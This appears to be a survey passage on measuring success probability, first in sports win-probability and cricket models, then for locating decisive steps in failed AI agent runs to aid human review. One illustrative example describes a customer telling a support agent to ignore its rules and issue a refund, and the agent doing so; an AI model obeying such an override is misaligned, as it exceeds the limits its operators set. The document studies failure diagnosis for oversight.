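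Win probabilities are also harder to interpret after a game, because the observer chooses which moment to examine once the result is known. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) studies the highest win probability that the losing team reached. Suppose two equal teams play, and ideal forecasts use everything known at the time and move without jumps. Each team starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.9 in five-ninths of games (0.5 ÷ 0.9). It loses a tenth of those, or one game in 18. The same is true of the other team, so in one game in nine the loser was at some point 90% likely to win. Someone searching lost games for collapses would therefore find many even with a perfect model.

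ESPN's basketball figures produced more extreme collapses than this benchmark allows. When a team's win probability first reached 95%, its implied chance of losing averaged 4.2%, but these teams lost 6.5% of the time. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner did not detect this excess in ESPN's football figures.

### A cricket model with exact credit and wrong probabilities

Mishra (2026), in *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models*, does not fit a model to results. In Twenty20 cricket each team bats once, for at most 120 balls, and its turn ends early if it loses ten wickets, meaning ten batters are out. The team that bats second knows how many runs it needs, so the balls left, wickets left and runs required describe its position on the scoreboard.

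Mishra collected 1,162 of these run chases from the Indian Premier League, or 130,029 balls. The three most recent seasons served as a test, and Mishra used the other 998 chases to estimate how likely each result of the next ball is, from no runs to six runs or a wicket. Everything else follows by backward induction, the method Palmer used for baseball, with p(o) as the probability of each result:

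V(s) = Σ p(o) × V(s after o)

The expected change on any ball is therefore exactly zero, and players earn credit only by doing better than expected from the position. The model also calculates each ball's leverage, scaled so that the average is 1. Leverage averaged 0.79 in the middle of the innings and 2.67 in the final over, the last six balls. Late balls are not always important, though. The last batter in the order bats mostly near the end but had an average leverage of only 0.24, because the match was usually decided by then.

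The probabilities themselves were wrong in a consistent way.

| Runs needed per six balls | Model's average win probability | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| 6–8 | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| 8–10 | 44.7% | 51.8% |
| 10–12 | 18.3% | 29.4% |
| 12–14 | 8.0% | 16.5% |
| 14–16 | 4.7% | 10.0% |

Teams won 29% of the time from positions that the model rated at 18%, but they won easy chases slightly less often than it predicted. Its estimates for single balls closely matched the real frequencies, but the model went wrong by treating each ball as independent of the last. Scoring comes in bursts of about three to five balls, which help teams win some difficult chases, and in dry spells, which cause them to lose some easy ones.

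Some grounds are easier to score on than others, which could also make good balls appear together. To check this, Mishra shuffled the balls within each innings, which keeps the conditions but destroys the order. The correlation between neighbouring balls fell from 0.044 to 0.008, so shared conditions explain only about 18% of the correlation. When Mishra simulated chases from stretches of 20 consecutive real balls instead of independent balls, the average calibration error fell by 26%. Mishra treats this reduction as a minimum, because the sequence still breaks where the stretches join.

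Fitting the win rate directly to the three numbers can improve predictions, but it distorts the credit for each ball. In the three test seasons, even a formula that used only the required scoring rate predicted results better than the full model did. However, more runs tend to follow after a batter hits a four, and the three numbers don't include whether the last ball went for four. The fitted probability is therefore a little too low at that moment and tends to rise over the next few balls, and the batter gets credit for the rise. Mishra concludes that one model cannot give both exact credit for each ball and calibrated probabilities.

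The conflict between calibration and having no predictable drift depends on how the position is described. A probability that used everything known at each moment would have both properties, and this is the ideal that Pipping-Gamón and Wyner start from. The conflict arises because the three numbers leave out something that affects the result. Mishra tried adding how long the batter had been in, which made no difference, but accepts that some richer description might work. Mishra presents the tradeoff as an observation about run chases in one league rather than a theorem.

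Even the exact credit needed correcting, because the batters' total over all the real chases was 62.3 wins when it should have been zero. The model's estimates of their chances were too low in close matches. Mishra removed the excess by subtracting from each ball's credit the average change on balls that began at a similar win probability. This cut the total for Virat Kohli, one of the league's best-known batters, from 3.83 wins to 2.25. Mishra recommends keeping two models, a calibrated one for reporting probabilities and the exact one for assigning credit.

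### Groups and neighbours

Mishra also tested how reliable the player rankings were by resampling whole innings at random. None of the 36 neighbouring pairs in the top-ten tables were statistically distinguishable. But the batter with the highest average leverage, a specialist in finishing innings, was clearly separate from the lowest-ranked of the batters who go in early, with a gap of 0.69 (interval 0.33 to 1.08). *Ranking with Confidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in 13 experts' rankings of football quarterbacks. There were distinct tiers, but most players were in a middle group that could not be ordered from the data.

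A list of moments sorted by score has the same weakness, and the scores at the top also tend to be too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes this as the winner's curse, in which the highest of several noisy estimates is probably highest partly by luck. Suppose a run has 60 steps, none of which matters, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will still average about 0.12, which looks like a serious mistake.

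Choosing the steps with the highest scores is still reasonable, because the curse affects the size of the scores more than which steps to choose. A reviewer with time for ten steps can use the scores to separate a high group from a low one, but whether a step came ninth or eleventh matters little. A gap of one or two percentage points between two options is not enough to call the lower one a mistake, unless the gap persists when the analyst redraws the data.

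## How can an agent's chance of success be measured at each step?

If someone can restore the files and the conversation as they stood after step 20 of a run, the same agent can carry on from there many times. Each new attempt is called a continuation, and the fraction of continuations that succeed is an estimate of the agent's chance of success at that step.

### Predicting from past runs

Companies that use agents already have archives of old runs, so applying the method from sport to them would take less compute than running continuations. *Continue or Restart?* tested the method on 147,002 archived coding runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. The researchers trained several models to predict success from the early part of a run. They paired successful and failed attempts at the same task and checked which one each model rated higher. 20,000 tokens into a run, a small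 language model trained to make these predictions rated the successful attempt higher in 50% of pairs, which is no better than guessing. The models could tell hard tasks from easy ones to some extent, but not which attempts at the same task were going well.

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) got much better results in *Divergent Paths* by giving their model examples from the task itself. They ran agents 50 times on each of their customer-service, function-calling and medical tasks and converted every action and observation into numbers that represent its meaning. With about 33 labelled runs of a task for comparison, the model rated a successful run above a failed one between 78% and 95% of the time, depending on the agent and the type of task. Those figures are for complete runs, in which the failure may already be obvious, so they are not directly comparable with early predictions.

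The model can also work with few examples. With two successful and two failed runs of a task, it did at least as well as the best simpler methods did with eight of each. For a task that came up only once, someone would still have to rerun the agent until it had both succeeded and failed, and the model would then only predict the chance of success. Continuations take more compute, but they measure the chance of success at a given step directly.

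### Restoring a run and continuing it

Shen and colleagues measured success probabilities this way, starting with 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real bug reports. They used two agents with the same software and a 100-step limit. The main agent ran on the language model Qwen3.6-27B and the other on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Anyone can download both models, so the researchers could keep them unchanged throughout the study.

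The main agent first attempted each task eight times. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. A task that the agent never solves has a success probability near zero from the start, so no step can lower that probability much. The study therefore uses failed runs only from the 21 tasks that the agent solved two to six times.

To restore a run, the researchers started a fresh copy of the task's computing environment and repeated the recorded commands in order. After every step, they compared the output and the changed files with the originals, ignoring harmless differences such as times and temporary file names. If anything else differed, they discarded the run, because continuations would then start from a situation the agent had never been in. They restored 70 of the 94 runs they tried (74%). The first mismatch typically came at step 17 and was almost always in printed output, such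 as a random token or a list in no fixed order. They ended up with 47 failed runs of the main agent and 60 of the smaller one.

For each continuation, the agent receives the recorded messages up to the chosen step, with nothing added, and goes on until it submits or runs out of steps. The task's own tests then decide whether it succeeded. Written out in full, with B for the limit of 100 steps, the success probability is

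V(t) = the probability that the agent succeeds if it resumes after step t with B − t steps left

Shen and colleagues start with eight continuations from each checkpoint, with checkpoints every five steps up to step 50 and every ten after that. Running continuations from every step would waste most of them on stretches where the chance of success barely changes. Where the estimates at two neighbouring checkpoints differ by at least 0.25, they sample the step halfway between, then repeat this in the half with the larger drop until the two ends are one step apart. They do this for up to three drops in a run. Finally, they raise the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32 to check that it is real.

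In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, 9 of 32 continuations started from the end of step 5 succeeded, but none of the 32 started from the end of step 6 did. Step 6 was a harmless file search, but the agent's reasoning in that step had settled on the wrong part of the code.

The researchers also look for the point of no return, the earliest step from which the success probability stays below 0.15 at 95% confidence. Eight continuations from a checkpoint are too few to establish this, because even if all eight fail, the true probability could still be as high as 0.25. The researchers therefore raise the number of continuations to 24, starting at the first checkpoint with no successes. If all 24 fail, the upper limit falls to 0.10 and the checkpoint qualifies, but a single success rules it out. They then work backwards to find the earliest step that qualifies.

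The 47 runs of the main agent took 15,576 continuations, or 331 each on average.

| Stage | Continuations per run |
|---|---|
| Screen the checkpoints | 111 |
| Narrow down the large drops | 35 |
| Confirm the largest drop | 72 |
| Find the point of no return | 58 |
| Test steps that language models had marked as mistakes | 55 |

The last row isn't needed to find the drops, so a curve alone takes about 276 continuations, which is still a lot of computing to explain one failure. If each continuation lasts 30 steps, or about half a typical run, 276 continuations take more than 8,000 steps. For jobs with time limits of two to ten hours, such as those Desai and colleagues set, the same procedure could take hundreds of hours of agent time per run.

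### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to fix a calendar program that shows some meetings a day late. The fault is in the code that converts time zones, but the agent looks elsewhere and fails after five steps. The last two columns give the standard error (roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the true value) for 8 and for 32 continuations.

| Step | Success probability after it | Value drop | Share of the loss | Standard error, 8 continuations | Standard error, 32 continuations |
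|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | | | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 1. Search for date code | 0.60 | 0 | 0% | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 2. Open the display code and decide the fault is there | 0.25 | 0.35 | 58% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 3. Run the display tests | 0.25 | 0 | 0% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 4. Edit the display code to subtract a day | 0.05 | 0.20 | 33% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 5. Submit | 0 | 0.05 | 8% | | |

The value drops add up to 0.60, the success probability at the start. Dividing each drop by 0.60 gives what Shen and colleagues call the step's responsibility share. Step 2 has the largest share, although it changed nothing on the computer. Submitting has a small share because until then the agent had a slight chance of noticing its mistake.

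The standard error of an estimate p from K continuations is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ K)

so it takes four times as many continuations to halve the error. A value drop has an error at both ends. The drop of 0.35 at step 2 has a standard error of 0.23 with 8 continuations at each end, which means it could easily be noise. With 32 at each end the standard error is 0.12, and the drop is about three times as large as that.

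It is harder to tell which drop is largest. The drop at step 2 is only 0.15 larger than the one at step 4, and comparing them requires four estimates. Even with 32 continuations per estimate, step 4 would appear to have the larger drop about one time in seven.

Small drops in success probability take too many continuations to measure in practice. The clearest fourth-down mistake that Romer found lowered win probability by about 0.03. For an agent with a success probability near 0.5, measuring a drop of that size with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 5,000 continuations from each of the two points being compared.

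### How reliable the measurements are

Noise in the estimates also creates false drops, because every chance dip and rebound looks like a loss followed by a recovery. Shen and colleagues deal with this by fitting a curve that can only fall or stay level. But this curve also hides real recoveries, and two of the 47 runs had a recovery too large to be explained by chance.

They tested the whole procedure by treating each fitted curve as the truth, generating artificial successes and failures from it, and searching for the decisive step again. They did this 20 times for each run. The search found the exact step in 28% of these trials and came within three steps in 47%. It found no clear drop in 36%.

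The same method did much better on artificial curves with one large drop. When the drop was at least 0.4, the method came within one step of it 94% of the time. Real runs often have several smaller drops that are hard to tell apart. Shen and colleagues conclude that benchmarks shouldn't score a method on whether it names the exact step. Reading a few steps on either side would make such errors matter less, but a reviewer would still look in the wrong place about half the time.

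Placing the checkpoints further apart reduced the average number of continuations from 276 to 230 with no loss of accuracy. Leaving out the confirmation stage reduced it to 147, but the search then found the exact step only 16% of the time.

Two other checks were reassuring, though fairly weak. For five runs, the researchers compared eight continuations from the start with the eight ordinary runs of the same task and found no significant difference, but samples that small would reveal only a large difference. They also repeated the screening at 30 points with new random seeds. The two estimates were identical at 21 points, and the largest gap was 0.38.

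Shen and colleagues consider the point of no return more robust than the decisive step because it comes with a stated confidence. Despite the name, an agent can still recover from a point where it has a 10% chance of success. The test can also miss the right step. In the calendar run, the true probability of success after step 4 is 0.05, so there is only a 29% chance that all 24 continuations from there would fail. Otherwise, step 4 would not qualify, and the test would place the point of no return at the end of the run.

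In two of the 47 real runs, the point of no return was step 0, before the agent had done anything. The agent had originally solved each of those tasks in two of eight runs. The researchers later made eight fresh attempts at each task and all 16 failed, so the original successes were probably lucky. Eight attempts are too few to establish an agent's initial chance of success.

### Redrawing one step redraws the rest

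*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests one step at a time. It keeps everything before the step unchanged, has the agent choose its action again, and lets the run continue to the end. Repeating this many times shows how often a new choice at that step would have made the failed run succeed.

When a step is redrawn, the agent also has to choose the later steps again, because the old ones were responses to the old choice. This makes early steps look more important than they are. Redrawing step 1 of the calendar run would rescue it 60% of the time, even though step 1 was harmless, because the agent would get another chance to avoid the mistake at step 2. Redrawing a step is the same experiment as running continuations from just before it, so the rescue rates for the five steps are 0.60, 0.60, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05.

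Shah picks the latest step at which redrawing still makes a difference statistically distinguishable from zero, and calls it the point of commitment. In the paper's example, a customer tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Redrawing the confirmation can't undo the refund. The point of commitment is the step where the agent decided to give the refund, not the one where it issued the payment.

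This rule works well when a run is lost at a single step, but less well when it is lost gradually. With 32 continuations for each step of the calendar run, about eight would succeed from just before step 4 and only one or two from just before step 5, so the rule would probably pick step 4, the wrong edit. With several hundred continuations, the small rescue rate at step 5 would be distinguishable from zero, and the rule would pick step 5, the submission. In either case, it would miss step 2, where the agent lost most of its chance. The point of commitment is useful for finding the last opportunity to save a run, but the value drop is better for finding the original mistake.

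Shah has tested the method only on small artificial models with a known cause. In one, the second of three steps decides the outcome, and the method identified it correctly. This is a sensible first test, but it doesn't show how the method performs on a real run with 60 steps.

### Failures that need two errors

In another of Shah's artificial models, the run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Shah's figures imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent redraws it. If the agent redraws both steps, the run fails with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If both errors stay in place, the run is certain to fail. Together the errors raise the probability of failure by 0.91, and the question is how to divide this increase between them.

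Testing one step at a time gives the wrong total for the effect of two errors. If the second error stays in place, redrawing the first step prevents the failure 70% of the time, and redrawing the second step while the first error stays in place does the same. These effects add up to 1.40, which is more than the two errors' combined effect. If the agent redraws the other step as well, keeping one error raises the probability of failure only from 0.09 to 0.30. Two effects of 0.21 add up to 0.42, which is less than the combined effect.

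The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoids this by averaging a step's effect over every order in which the errors could be put in place. Here each error adds 0.21 if it comes first in the order and 0.70 if it comes after the other one:

Shapley value of each error = (0.21 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.455

The two values add up to exactly 0.91. Shah estimated 0.44 and 0.45 from simulated runs, and about zero for a third step that had no effect.

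Value drops also add up to the right total, but the size of each drop depends on which error the agent made first. In this example, the success probability would fall from 0.91 to 0.70 at the earlier error and from 0.70 to 0 at the later one, so the later error would get 77% of the loss. That split makes sense for someone watching the run, because the run was still likely to succeed after the first error. But it is misleading for an engineer who wants to prevent the failure, because correcting either step would have been enough.

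Sometimes two faults are present and either is enough to cause a failure on its own. Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, planted such pairs in a simulation of payment processing, where messages between systems could arrive late or go missing. Repairing one fault changed nothing because the other still caused the loss, so a method that repaired them one at a time gave both a score of zero. Sharma instead searched for the smallest set of faults that had to be repaired together to prevent the loss, and this identified the planted cause every time.

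The search for the smallest set needed an average of 2.3 reruns per case, compared with 280 for Shapley values. Sharma could use single reruns because the simulated agents were programs that always acted the same way in the same situation. With a language model, each rerun would become a batch of continuations. The number of combinations of steps also doubles with every step added to a run, so Shah estimates Shapley values from a random sample of orders. Shapley values seem impractical for all the steps of a long run, but they could be useful for dividing responsibility among a few suspect steps.

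### Choosing what to compare a step with

A step is only good or bad compared with an alternative. Shen and colleagues compare it with what the same agent would do on average, as does Shah. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a corrected action. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections, and the run continues from each one. The step scores 1 if at least one correction leads to success and 0 otherwise. In tests on school mathematics, short programs and web research, *CausalFlow* found a successful correction for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

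That figure is probably too high. On the web-research tasks, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, and nobody reran it. The team checked a sample of these predicted successes by hand and found that roughly one in ten was wrong. The model that proposed corrections was also given the right answer and told not to use it directly. Withholding the answer lowered the results by 21 percentage points on one of the web benchmarks and by 6 on the other.

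Taking the best of three attempts can also make a correction seem to help when the agent succeeded by luck. Suppose the agent generates its later steps again after each correction, and its chance of success at that point is 0.25. Even if none of the three corrections changes that chance, at least one attempt will succeed 58% of the time.

Another method is to compare the results with and without a step. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of such methods, defines an event's contribution as the result with the event minus the result after deleting or neutralising it. In *Bridge Evidence* (2026), Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee applied this to a search agent. They deleted one document at a time from the results the agent had read and reran everything that followed, which gave 23,322 measurements.

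One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early document named the governor, Linda Lingle, but didn't mention her party. It looked useless by itself, but without the name the agent didn't know whom to search for next. The typical deletion changed nothing, however, and on average the answers were very slightly better with a document missing. The agent was rerun only once for each deletion, so many individual scores may reflect chance differences in its later searches.

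These comparisons can give very different scores to the same action. In the billing run, the probability of success was 0.10 after the wrong edit and would have been 0.90 after the right one. The table shows how much the wrong edit reduced the probability of success under each comparison, for an agent that makes this error 25% of the time and for one that makes it 95% of the time.

| Compared with | Agent that errs 1 time in 4 | Agent that errs 95 times in 100 |
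|---|---|---|
| The agent's average choice | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04 |
| The correct edit | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
| Submitting with no edit | 0 − 0.10 = −0.10 | 0 − 0.10 = −0.10 |

With no edit, the original fault remains and the hidden tests are certain to fail. Compared with making no edit, even the wrong edit slightly improved the chance of success.

The agent's average choice is a suitable baseline for decisions about restarting, while leaving the action out is more useful for finding waste, such as unnecessary searches. For human review, the correct action seems the best baseline because a reviewer may know something the agent doesn't, but someone has to know what that action is. Sharma used the best of seven standard actions and points out that a better action outside the list would make the agent's choice look worse.

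### When the measurement is not possible

All these methods require going back to an earlier point in the run. Shen and colleagues could do this because their agents worked on isolated copies of software with no network connection. But many agents can take actions with lasting effects. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists deleting a record, submitting a form, sending a message and making a payment as examples. If an agent emailed a customer at step 12, continuations from step 10 could send the customer dozens more emails. A company could replace the real tools with simulated ones, as Shah did, but it would then measure the chance of success in the simulation.

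The outside world may also have changed since the run. Liu and Li note that websites and tools get updated, and that a text log doesn't record the hidden state of an outside service. Providers also retire old model versions, and continuations with a newer version would measure a different agent's chance of success.

Even when a rerun is possible, redrawing only the agent's choices can misidentify the cause of a failure. In one of Sharma's simulated cases, a message confirming a customer's payment went missing. The agent kept checking, saw no payment and passed the case on, which left the merchant $28 worse off. A method that could change only the agent's actions attributed the whole loss to the agent's failure to ship the goods at the start, when the agent had no evidence that the customer had paid. Restoring the missing message would have prevented the loss without any change to the agent.

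Sharma therefore splits each loss into three parts:

- the loss in the actual run minus the same agent's loss with all messages working
- that agent's loss with all messages working minus the loss of the best available agent in the same conditions
- the loss that remains even for the best available agent

For one simulated agent, these made up 59%, 17% and 23% of the total loss. A drop in value does not distinguish between them, so a reviewer who finds a large drop still has to check whether the agent could have known better.

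The number of steps left also affects the results. With a 100-step limit, a continuation from step 80 has only 20 steps left, so the chance of success can fall simply because the agent is running out of steps. In Shen and colleagues' study, about 31% of the main agent's continuations used up all their steps. When the researchers screened ten runs again with the full 100 steps available from every checkpoint, the decisive step moved later in four of them. For the smaller agent, 58% of continuations ran out of steps, and the decisive step moved later in all ten runs they checked. An estimate used to decide whether to restart a run has to take the limit into account, but a reviewer looking for errors could easily mistake a shortage of steps for a bad decision.

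Using continuations also requires a quick, automatic way to judge the finished work. Hidden tests provide one for bug fixes. But if an agent has written a market analysis, someone would have to grade hundreds of alternative versions, which would take far longer than reading the original run.

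## Do a few steps decide how a run ends?

Reading a few steps is enough only if those steps have most of the effect on the outcome. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault describe a coding agent that has decided to look at why the tests fail. Its chance of fixing the bug is nearly the same whether it runs every test, runs only the failing one or opens a saved log. Its decision about which part of the program contains the bug matters more, because the rest of the run follows from that choice.

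In their terms, the agent is in a routine state when it chooses how to look at the tests, and in a critical state when it chooses where to look for the bug. They call the share of steps taken in critical states the decision density, ρ.

Any effect on the final result, however small, makes a state critical. In the fictional billing run, the success probability changed at four of the seven steps, so at least four of the states were critical. If only changes of 0.20 or more counted, just one state would be critical, the one where the agent made the wrong edit. Pernot and Retault accept that real states vary in how routine they are, and leave the choice of a threshold to later work.

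### What low density does to training

Pernot and Retault wanted to explain why some agents learn slowly. Some training methods give every step of a run the same credit, based on the final result, while others estimate the advantage of each step. In a routine state every action has an advantage of zero, so step-by-step credit doesn't change how likely the agent is to choose any of them. Whole-run credit makes the chosen action more likely after a success and less likely after a failure. These changes cancel out on average, but they add noise in any one batch of runs.

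Adding routine steps to a task with a fixed number of critical steps leaves the useful signal unchanged, but the standard deviation of the noise from whole-run credit grows with the square root of the run's length. Pernot and Retault proved that the signal-to-noise ratio of step-by-step credit, divided by that of whole-run credit, therefore grows in proportion to 1 ÷ √ρ, where ρ, the decision density, is the fraction of steps that are critical. This quotient is five times larger when one step in 25 is critical than when every step is. The proof assumes perfect estimates of each step's advantage. With noisy estimates, the quotient stops growing once the noise outweighs the decision density.

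Pernot and Retault tested the formula in an artificial game called Diluted Doors. At some points in the game only one door is right, and between those points every path leads to an equivalent position. When one step in 51 was critical, step-by-step credit had 17.4 times the signal-to-noise ratio of whole-run credit, compared with 2.3 times when every step was critical, which is close to the predicted increase. The practical benefit was smaller. Whole-run credit needed about twice as many training steps as step-by-step credit at the lowest density of critical steps, and about the same number at the highest. The player was a small neural network, and Pernot and Retault did not measure decision density in real language-model agents, so their result does not show that only a few steps matter in those agents' runs.

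In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied a real web-research agent. At each step of a failed run, a stronger model proposed five other actions. The researchers selected steps where a scoring model rated the agent's action low and an alternative high. They then had the agent continue from each of these alternatives and kept the steps where one led to success. Training on these steps, 16% of the total, improved the agent's results on two sets of research questions by 37% and 26%, and worked better than training on every step.

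This suggests that a minority of steps contain much of what an agent can learn from its failures. However, the researchers didn't test alternatives at the steps the scoring model didn't select, so some of those may have mattered too. For a run of 2,347 steps, 16% would still be about 375 steps to read.

### Which alternatives count

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs were looking for critical states well before language-model agents existed. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, defined them by how much better the best action is than a random one:

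value of the best action − average value of all possible actions > threshold

On an empty motorway, a self-driving car can speed up or drift a little without harm, so its choice of action makes little difference. The choice matters much more when the car in front brakes hard, because most actions then lead to a crash.

*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2020) used the variance of the action values instead. In a maze divided by a line of cliffs with a single gap, the cell in the gap scored highest. A program that usually took its best-known action in critical states and experimented elsewhere learned the shortest path in a median of 6,450 steps, compared with 22,815 for a program that experimented everywhere. But Karino and colleagues labelled the top 10% of states critical by definition, so their results don't show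 how many states matter. In their harder tasks, any share from 5% to 50% worked about equally well.

These definitions can contradict the one in *Drowning in Routine*. If a car always brakes in time, the moment before it brakes is critical for Huang and colleagues, because most possible actions would cause a crash. But that moment is routine for Pernot and Retault, because they consider only actions the car might really take, and this car always brakes. By their definition, an agent that makes the same wrong edit every time is also in a routine state, even if another edit would have saved the run.

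Counting every possible action doesn't work well for an agent with a command line, though. The agent could delete the whole project at any step, so every step would count as critical unless researchers limit the count to plausible alternatives.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether critical states help people supervise a machine. They trained two programs to steer a simulated car, one for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. The two crashed about equally often, but the less-trained program failed in some simple situations. Sixty people saw either ten critical states, a minute of driving, or actions in random states from each program. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in new traffic situations. Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the less-trained program. Their trust ratings differed in the same direction,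 but not significantly.

That is encouraging for showing people selected moments, although these people were judging a program's general ability, not looking for the error in one failed run. In a simpler study with the video game Pong, 72 people saw sets of critical states that Huang and colleagues had made up. Their trust fell clearly when the program made a wrong move in one of these states, but not when the set left out a situation that the program should have treated as critical. Reviewers who see only selected steps may likewise fail to notice when an important one is missing.

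### Sudden and gradual failure

The most direct evidence about language-model agents comes from the curves that Shen and colleagues measured with continuations. They call a failure a cliff if a single value drop makes up at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. Of the main agent's 47 failed runs, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. The smaller agent's failures split similarly, with 20 cliffs and 40 erosions. In the main agent's median run, the largest drop made up 39% of the loss.

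One of the cliffs came in a run where the agent was working on a bug in Requests, a Python library for web requests. At step 24 the agent decided that a security fix in Python itself explained the bug, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test that idea. Of the continuations that started before the script, 6 of 16 succeeded, compared with only 2 of 24 that started after it.

In a run on the algebra library SymPy, the chance of success fell gradually instead. It was about 0.75 after step 5. At step 7 the agent formed a wrong theory about where an invalid number came from, and 20 of 32 continuations from there still succeeded. The chance of success then dwindled over the next twenty steps as the agent pursued the theory, which a reviewer could have corrected at any point along the way. A gradual loss can therefore come from one bad idea that the agent becomes less and less likely to drop, rather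 than from many separate mistakes.

Calling 17 of the runs cliffs also overstates the size of their drops. Four of the 17 started with a success probability of 0.12 or less, so their drops could not be larger than that. In four of the 17, including some of the same runs, the search could only place the drop within a stretch of two to five steps. Multiplying each run's starting probability by the share lost in its largest drop gives the size of that drop. The median across all 47 runs was between 0.17 and 0.18, and only seven runs had a drop of 0.3 or more. By comparison, one double lowered the Cubs' win probability by 0.363.

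Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, goes further and argues that runs fail gradually, not through a single pivotal mistake. Lee compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, using three runs by each of 22 models on 108 tasks. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in most of the successful runs by other developers' models, then measured how closely each run matched the list. Failed runs matched it about as well as successful ones at 10%, 25% and 50% of the way through, and a significant gap appeared only at 75%. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 23 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

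This is weak evidence against sudden failure. If each run went wrong at a single step, but that step came at a different point in each run, the average gap over hundreds of runs would still widen gradually. The measure also records only which tools a model used, and an agent that settles on the wrong diagnosis can keep using the right tools for a long time.

### Early steps and wrong ideas

In Shen and colleagues' study, the decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the main agent's runs and 27% of the way through the smaller agent's. In 35 of the main agent's 47 runs, it came no later than the first edit, while the agent was still exploring. But in 12 runs it fell in the second half. Seven of those runs had used up all 100 steps, so some of the late decisive steps may reflect the agent running out of steps rather than making a bad decision.

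Reads, such as opening a file or searching the code, made up 81% of the decisive steps, but they also made up 75% of all steps, so this is little evidence that reads are especially risky. Picking one step at random from each run would give about 35 reads, and the actual number was 38. Only 6% of the decisive steps were edits, so someone who reviewed only the edits would miss nearly all of the decisive steps.

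In the runs that Shen and colleagues read closely, the agent usually lost its chance of success by adopting a wrong diagnosis, as in the Matplotlib run, not through the search or test script itself. A reviewer who sees only the commands would have little reason to stop at such a step, so reviewers also need to read the agent's written reasoning.

Web agents show a similar pattern. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) aligns successful and failed runs of the same task at the states they share. For most agents, the most common first wrong step was opening the wrong item's page, which accounted for 33% to 79% of cases. This shows where the runs diverged, but not how much that step reduced the agent's chance of success.

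Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for important moments inside the reasoning itself. They studied the working that a language model writes before it answers a maths problem, one sentence at a time. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. Many of the replacement sentences meant much the same as the original, so they kept only the continuations where the meaning differed. They then compared the two sets of final answers:

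importance = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) ÷ q(x))

p(x) is how often the model reached answer x after a different sentence, and q(x) is how often it reached x after the original. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of frequencies match and grows as they differ more. Unlike a value drop, it also detects a switch from one wrong answer to another.

Leaving out the similar replacements partly solves the problem of habits. A sentence that the model writes 95 times in 100 can still score highly, even though its value drop would be close to zero. But only about five of the 100 continuations would remain for estimating what happens when the model writes something different.

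Sentences where the model made a plan, or expressed doubt and turned back, scored higher on average than sentences where it recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, calculations seemed to matter most. The answer changes when a calculation is finished, even if an earlier plan already made that calculation inevitable.

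One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is written as 110, without a leading zero, and each of the other four 6s takes four digits. The model was at first heading toward 20, the result of counting four digits for every 6. Its chance of being right fell steadily until sentence 13, where it set out to convert the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. Interrupting the model at that sentence did not show this improvement, because it had not yet done the conversion.

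The study covers 20 solutions to ten problems. It compares averages for types of sentence, so it doesn't show how few sentences account for most of the influence. But as in the coding runs, choosing a direction mattered more than carrying it out.

### Tasks where the result hardly varies

Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, the same range that Shen and colleagues used for their failed runs. Both groups excluded tasks where repeated attempts nearly always ended the same way, which make up most agent tasks.

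| Attempts | Always succeeded | Always failed | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, main agent: 150 tasks, 8 runs each | 77 (51%) | 28 (19%) | 45 (30%) |
| Shen and colleagues, smaller agent: 150 tasks, 8 runs each | 14 (9%) | 65 (43%) | 71 (47%) |
| Lee, 22 models: 2,286 pairs of model and task, 3 runs each | 286 (12.5%) | 1,485 (65.0%) | 515 (22.5%) |

On 105 of the main agent's 150 tasks, the repeated runs showed no sign that any step decided the result. Some steps may still have done so, because an agent with a true success probability of 0.69 would succeed eight times in a row about 5% of the time.

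The imbalance is greater among the failures, which are what a reviewer would want explained. The main agent failed 380 of its 1,200 initial runs. Of those failures, 280 were on tasks it solved once or never, and only 84 were on the 21 tasks that Shen and colleagues drew on. The other 16 were single failures on tasks it otherwise always solved. Shen and colleagues consider these single failures uninformative because the success probability would stay near 1 until late in the run. That seems a poor reason for a reviewer to ignore them, since success was almost certain and one or two steps may well explain why the agent failed.

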